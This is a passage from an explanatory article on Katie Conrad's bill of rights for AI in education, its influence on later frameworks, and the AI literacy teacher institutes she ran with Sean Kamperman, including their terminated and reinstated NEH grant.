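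A later experiment partly supports their worry about learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave secondary school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students without access, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. The results fit both Goodlad and Conrad's fear that students will rely on the tool and Conrad's hope for systems built with educators.

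Some of the article's technical claims are out of date. The authors wrote that chatbots could not properly identify their sources even when connected to the internet. Current systems routinely link to the pages they have searched, though students still need to check that a page supports the answer.

### Later bills of rights

The Education Blueprint's influence is clearest in *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators* (Amendola, Bass and colleagues, 2024), which came out in May 2024 from the EngageAI Institute, a research centre with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It names the White House Blueprint and Conrad's as particular inspirations and proposes six rights for schoolteachers: support, agency, fairness, equitable access, advocacy and information. Agency closely resembles Conrad's autonomy, and advocacy includes the freedom to resist a tool.

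They were also more explicit than Conrad about what a right can be without legal force, defining it as a "justified claim on others" that appeals to shared standards, even if the law might not support it. But they started from a different position, because they wrote for teachers who wanted to use AI. Their right to support covers the hardware, software and training teachers need to do so, and equitable access means high-quality tools for students as well as teachers. Their list has no separate rights for students. In *Educational Rights in a Future of AI*, published later on the institute's website, Humburg (2026) argued that students and teachers both need rights to protect their privacy and agency.

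In April 2026 the advocacy group Student Defense published a "Student AI Bill of Rights" and asked colleges to adopt it. Student Defense (2026) called it the first of its kind for higher education. Conrad's list had covered university students nearly three years earlier, and both documents include notice of automated decisions, human review, appeals and control over creative work. The announcement does not mention her. The claim to be first is more plausible if it refers to a framework that colleges can formally sign. The bill also covers admissions and students' finances as well as the classroom, and its right to share in AI's benefits requires colleges to prepare students to work with AI.

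That last right marks the main disagreement with Conrad. She wrote when companies and journalists were urging teachers to adopt chatbots, and most of the rights she proposed help people question or refuse AI. The later authors kept many of those protections but worried more about students who might be left without good tools or the skill to use them.

Conrad's work also reached people who train teachers. AAC&U lists her among the first advisers to Harvard's AI Pedagogy Project, and the City University of New York's Critical AI Literacy Institute includes the Education Blueprint in the 2025 bibliography on its *Research* page. The bibliography also lists a 2024 slide deck by Bali, who writes in its title that critical AI literacy "is not enough" and proposes adding literacies of care and equity.

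## Teacher institutes and public opposition to AI adoption, 2023 to 2026

The Education Blueprint gave teachers a right to professional development, and Conrad had begun organising such training before it went online. She runs the AI & Digital Literacy project with Sean Kamperman, who joined the Kansas English department in 2022 and specialises in rhetoric, technical writing and disability studies. Their partner is the National Humanities Center, a research institute in North Carolina that also trains teachers.

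The project began on 1 June 2023 with a one-day summit at the university's Hall Center for the Humanities. Thirty-five teachers from high schools, community colleges and universities attended. Many had asked beforehand for help detecting AI-written work. Conrad and Kamperman distrusted AI detectors, so they focused instead on redesigning assignments and demonstrating where chatbots fail.

In the main exercise, teachers planned three versions of an assignment on part of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. One ignored AI, another anticipated that students might use it, and the third allowed or required it. An afternoon was too short to rethink even one assignment. The teachers said that they had no time to write AI policies, and that the few schools with policies had not consulted them.

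### The 2024 institute

The first full institute ran at the Hall Center from 3 to 7 June 2024, for teachers in the Kansas City region. Of 33 applicants, 27 got places and 23 attended: 20 teachers, two librarians and an IT specialist. The Hall Family Foundation and the William T. Kemper Foundation sponsored the institute, according to the University of Kansas' *Professors collaborate with National Humanities Center to bring first AI & Digital Literacy* (2024). Some local schools had openly adopted AI platforms, while others had banned them.

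Conrad and Kamperman describe the week in "Building Critical AI Literacy" (2025), an article in Thresholds in Education. Scholars gave talks on literary uses of text generators, accessibility, resisting AI hype and the teaching of analytical writing. A session on ethics covered energy use, labour, copyright and bias. Participants spent most afternoons on practical work, which Conrad and Kamperman say led to insights that discussion alone would not have produced.

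On the first day, groups played students and had chatbots write parts of an essay on climate change. They saw how easily students could use the tools to bypass a conventional assignment. But much of the "research" consisted of links to sources that did not exist, and the prose was bland or stereotyped. The next day they tried Khanmigo and MagicSchool, two products that generate lesson plans and quizzes for teachers. Many saw the appeal, but they also asked whether the time saved would go to students, or whether schools would cut staff and give the remaining teachers more work.

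Teams then designed five lessons, all of which use AI:

- A grammar lesson for community colleges teaches the passive voice through AI-generated skits. MagicSchool's assistant, a unicorn called Raina, sometimes found passives where there were none, so the lesson also raises the question of whether a chatbot knows grammar.
- High school students generate a biography and look for its errors.
- Younger students read Shakespeare with the help of AI paraphrases in different dialects. One of the tools is Latimer, whose makers designed it to reflect Black and brown people's history and culture better, which opens a discussion of bias.
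- Students have MagicSchool write a song in a particular singer's style, then help write the criteria for judging it.
- College students program chatbots to act as a friend or an enemy. The team had started to wonder why ChatGPT was always so polite.

The teachers also drafted policies for a classroom, a school or a district. They had to decide whom each policy was for, which tools it covered and what would happen if someone broke it. Two participants later wrote a policy blueprint for a local school district, which is the most concrete result Conrad and Kamperman report. They describe the response to their surveys as enthusiastic but give no figures, and all the participants had chosen to apply. Exercises that depend on AI's mistakes also become outdated quickly, while the questions about workload are still open.

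### The federal grant and its termination

In September 2024 Conrad and Kamperman won $218,732 from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to hold a national institute. The University of Kansas was one of four institutions to receive this type of grant that year, according to the university's *KU English professors awarded NEH grant for 2025 AI, digital literacy institute* (2024). Conrad welcomed the "financial support and time for teachers to think critically". The grant covered both schools and colleges, which the NEH normally funds through separate programmes.

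In early April 2025, two months before the institute, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The Kansas award was among them, as the University of Kansas' *New guide helps educators build critical AI literacy* confirmed that September. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, called the cuts the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history. She found that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending, had exercised the decisive authority over which grants to end.

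The institute still took place on the Kansas campus. The National Humanities Center had announced it for 2 to 6 June in *AI and Digital Literacy 2025*, inviting humanities teachers from schools and colleges across the country and promising them a stipend. The programme again combined talks and tool demonstrations with work on assignments and policies. It is unclear who replaced the lost funding. The centre's announcement predates the cut and names the NEH as funder, and the university's later account doesn't mention a replacement. The Hall Family Foundation is a plausible source, since AAC&U lists it as a partner in the continuing project, but the listing may refer only to its support in 2024.

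On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. CBS News reported that DOGE staff had not examined the applications and had used ChatGPT to help produce reasons for ending grants. It is not known whether they did so for the Kansas project, which was meant to teach critical thinking about such tools.

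The ruling should have revived the award. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, said the court had ordered the government to reinstate every terminated grant. In June, the NEH confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) that it was doing so. No public source confirms that Kansas has received the money. The institute that the award was meant to fund had ended a year earlier, so the benefit to the project would depend on whether the NEH paid past costs or allowed a new event.

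A related institute ran at the University of Tulsa from 21 to 25 July 2025, with Conrad and Kamperman among the facilitators. The National Humanities Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Literacy* names ConsumerAffairs, a consumer reviews company, as the funder. The institute was mainly for teachers of grades 6 to 12 in Oklahoma and neighbouring states, though the center lists participants from as far away as Georgia and North Carolina.

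The project's work in 2026 is harder to trace. AAC&U calls the project ongoing, but the National Humanities Center lists dated events for Tulsa only from 2024 and 2025.

### Teaching about AI without requiring its use

In "Building Critical AI Literacy", Conrad and Kamperman complain that most training in AI teaches people to use products and covers very little ethics. The ethics it does cover is usually about when to use a chatbot and how to disclose it. This leaves out how companies obtained their data, who did the low-paid work of preparing it and how much energy the systems consume. Conrad and Kamperman want teachers to consider these questions before deciding whether to use AI at all.

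They contrast this with a framework from Barnard College in which learners first understand AI, then apply it, analyse it and finally create it. They think this makes critical thinking just one more step towards using and building AI. They also object to the assumption that everyone will have to adopt AI, which they find even among educators who take ethics seriously. One example is the remark by Cynthia Breazeal of MIT that "the AI genie is out of the bottle".

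Conrad and Kamperman compare the present with the early 1990s, when enthusiasts promised that personal computers and the internet would make education more equal. Some writing scholars doubted it at the time, and Conrad and Kamperman think later misinformation and political polarisation proved the optimists wrong. They also draw on Antonio Byrd of the University of Missouri-Kansas City, a speaker at the 2024 institute, who argued that past alarms about a "literacy crisis" had often served to impose outside agendas on classrooms. This history is good reason to distrust promises about what AI will do for pupils, but it is weaker evidence that AI adoption is avoidable, because schools adopted the internet anyway.

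Some people complained that so much attention to harm discouraged teachers from exploring AI's benefits. Conrad and Kamperman admitted they were in an "uncomfortable position", because teachers already rely on social media and other technologies with similar faults. They replied that discussing AI was a chance to reconsider those technologies too. They also planned to teach more about how language models work, since teachers who don't understand the technology are easier to mislead with hype.

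### Does learning need friction?

Technology companies often promise to remove friction, meaning anything that slows a user down. Conrad and Kamperman want to put "productive friction" back, so that teachers stop and notice what a smooth product hides. Conrad had made a related argument in "Friction v. Magic", a 2024 post in her newsletter. She argued that developers of time-saving tools for teachers treat the quizzes and lesson plans they automate as the part of teaching that matters, and overlook the relationship between teacher and student.

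Kamperman has applied the idea more directly to students. In a September 2025 interview with the University of Kansas about the article, he said that people learning to write probably learn to handle a text through friction. He also considered AI good at drafting rubrics and matching lesson plans to state standards. The university's account does not quote Conrad, so these views can be attributed only to Kamperman.

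The Turkish mathematics experiment of 2024 supports Kamperman's version, since students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they no longer had access to it. Marc Watkins and Stephen Monroe, who edited the issue of Thresholds in Education containing the article, also cite a 2025 Microsoft survey of more than 300 knowledge workers. The survey linked heavy use of generative AI with weaker critical thinking, but it relied on self-reports and cannot prove that AI was the cause.

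In the Turkish experiment, a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm, even though hints also remove friction. The results therefore support protecting the specific effort a lesson is meant to exercise. A student learning to build an argument needs to struggle with the argument but gains little from struggling to format a bibliography.

Conrad is concerned with how teachers choose their tools. To test whether an institute improves those choices, researchers would have to see whether teachers who had attended one made better decisions about AI than similar teachers who had not.

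Watkins and Monroe were more favourable to teaching with AI than Conrad and Kamperman were. They distrusted AI companies but thought Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was "probably right" to urge everyone to adopt AI fast. Students were already using chatbots heavily, often to get quick answers. Watkins and Monroe argued that teachers who refused to discuss this would leave AI companies to shape students' habits, so they wanted open conversation and guided use instead of policing. Their disagreement with Conrad is partly one of emphasis, since her institutes also had teachers try the tools, and Watkins spoke at the one in Tulsa.

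The chair of the UC San Diego Academic Senate has argued for AI tools on grounds of fairness. A chatbot can help a student who is working at 2 a.m. or is ashamed to ask a basic question in class. Some students arrive badly prepared through no fault of their own, and the chair thinks universities should embrace tools that help them, as a supplement to teaching. This is a better reason to adopt AI than fear of falling behind, because it starts from what students need. But it depends on the tools working for those students, and someone who gets a quick answer at 2 a.m. may not learn much from it.

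### Conrad's public positions in 2025

Conrad has made her criticisms while working within mainstream academic organisations. She is on the faculty of AAC&U's Institute on AI, Pedagogy, and the Curriculum. AAC&U also lists her as College Faculty Fellow for Humanities Advancement and a fellow of the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics at Kansas, and as an adviser to the AI Pedagogy Project at Harvard's metaLAB. In the 2025 article, she and Kamperman say that she advised on the special rapporteur for education's recommendations on AI to the United Nations.

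Human rights were also the subject of Conrad's interview with Helen Beetham, who writes about education and technology. Beetham released "Talking with Katie Conrad about AI and human rights" as an episode of Imperfect Offerings on 14 April 2025, less than two weeks after the NEH terminations. In her introduction, she called the Education Blueprint one of the first responses to AI that "really spoke to me" and introduced Conrad as an associate editor of *Critical AI*. Beetham thought an approach based on human rights was critical, both as a defence against AI's inequities and because it would give the Education Blueprint something the White House Blueprint lacked, a basis that does not depend on who governs the United States.

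In an October 2025 post, Conrad promoted the Library of Babel Group, an international coalition of educators "confronting and resisting" surveillance, automation and the conversion of education into data. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology hosts the group's initial work. The group is named after a Jorge Luis Borges story, which it interprets partly as a warning about "words without thoughts". Conrad ended her post with "Join us", which suggests that she is a member, but the group's page does not list its members.

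On 10 November, Conrad wrote on Bluesky that she had "hit the breaking point" with the University of Michigan, where she had studied, after hearing about its planned data centre in Ypsilanti. She had put aside her other writing to publish "A letter to my alma mater", about the university's embrace of AI, and had sent it to Michigan's fundraisers.

According to Jesse Klein's *Artificial Intelligence's Energy Demands* (2025), the University of Michigan was the first university to offer custom AI tools to its staff and students, including free access to leading commercial models. The planned facility is a $1.25 billion project with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Heydari (2025) reported in *When AI Comes to Town* that its supercomputers would be used for energy modelling, AI research and national security work, and that many residents were uneasy about the environmental effects.

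The University of Michigan (2025) replied to such criticism that December. It distinguished the research facility from a commercial data centre and said it had met township officials many times since November 2024. In June 2026 Debbie Dingell, a Michigan congresswoman, wrote to both institutions that the university had not been transparent with the community.

The data centre is a harder case for Conrad than the chatbot licences because in 2023 she hoped universities would build alternatives to the big companies' models, which would require large computers. She probably did not have in mind a facility shared with a nuclear weapons laboratory, but local objections to power and water use could also apply to a project she preferred.

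Conrad's main objections have changed little since 2023, but her response to institutions has hardened. In *AI, Digital Literacy, & Ethics Educators' Summit*, their slides for the first summit, Conrad and Kamperman asked how to teach students to use AI ethically and how to share its benefits fairly. They thought AI would harm critical thinking if students used it instead of thinking, but "maybe not" if they questioned its output and used it to extend their own ideas. They also quoted Maha Bali's definition of critical AI literacy, which begins with the basic skill of using AI. Two years later they put understanding AI ahead of using it, and by that autumn Conrad was recruiting for a group committed to resistance.

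The slides differ from Conrad's Bluesky posts partly because she wrote them with a colleague for teachers with mixed views, while on Bluesky she spoke for herself. She also had not given up on AI altogether. Nine days before she announced the Michigan letter, she praised a talk by the researcher Sasha Luccioni for suggesting "alternative AI futures".
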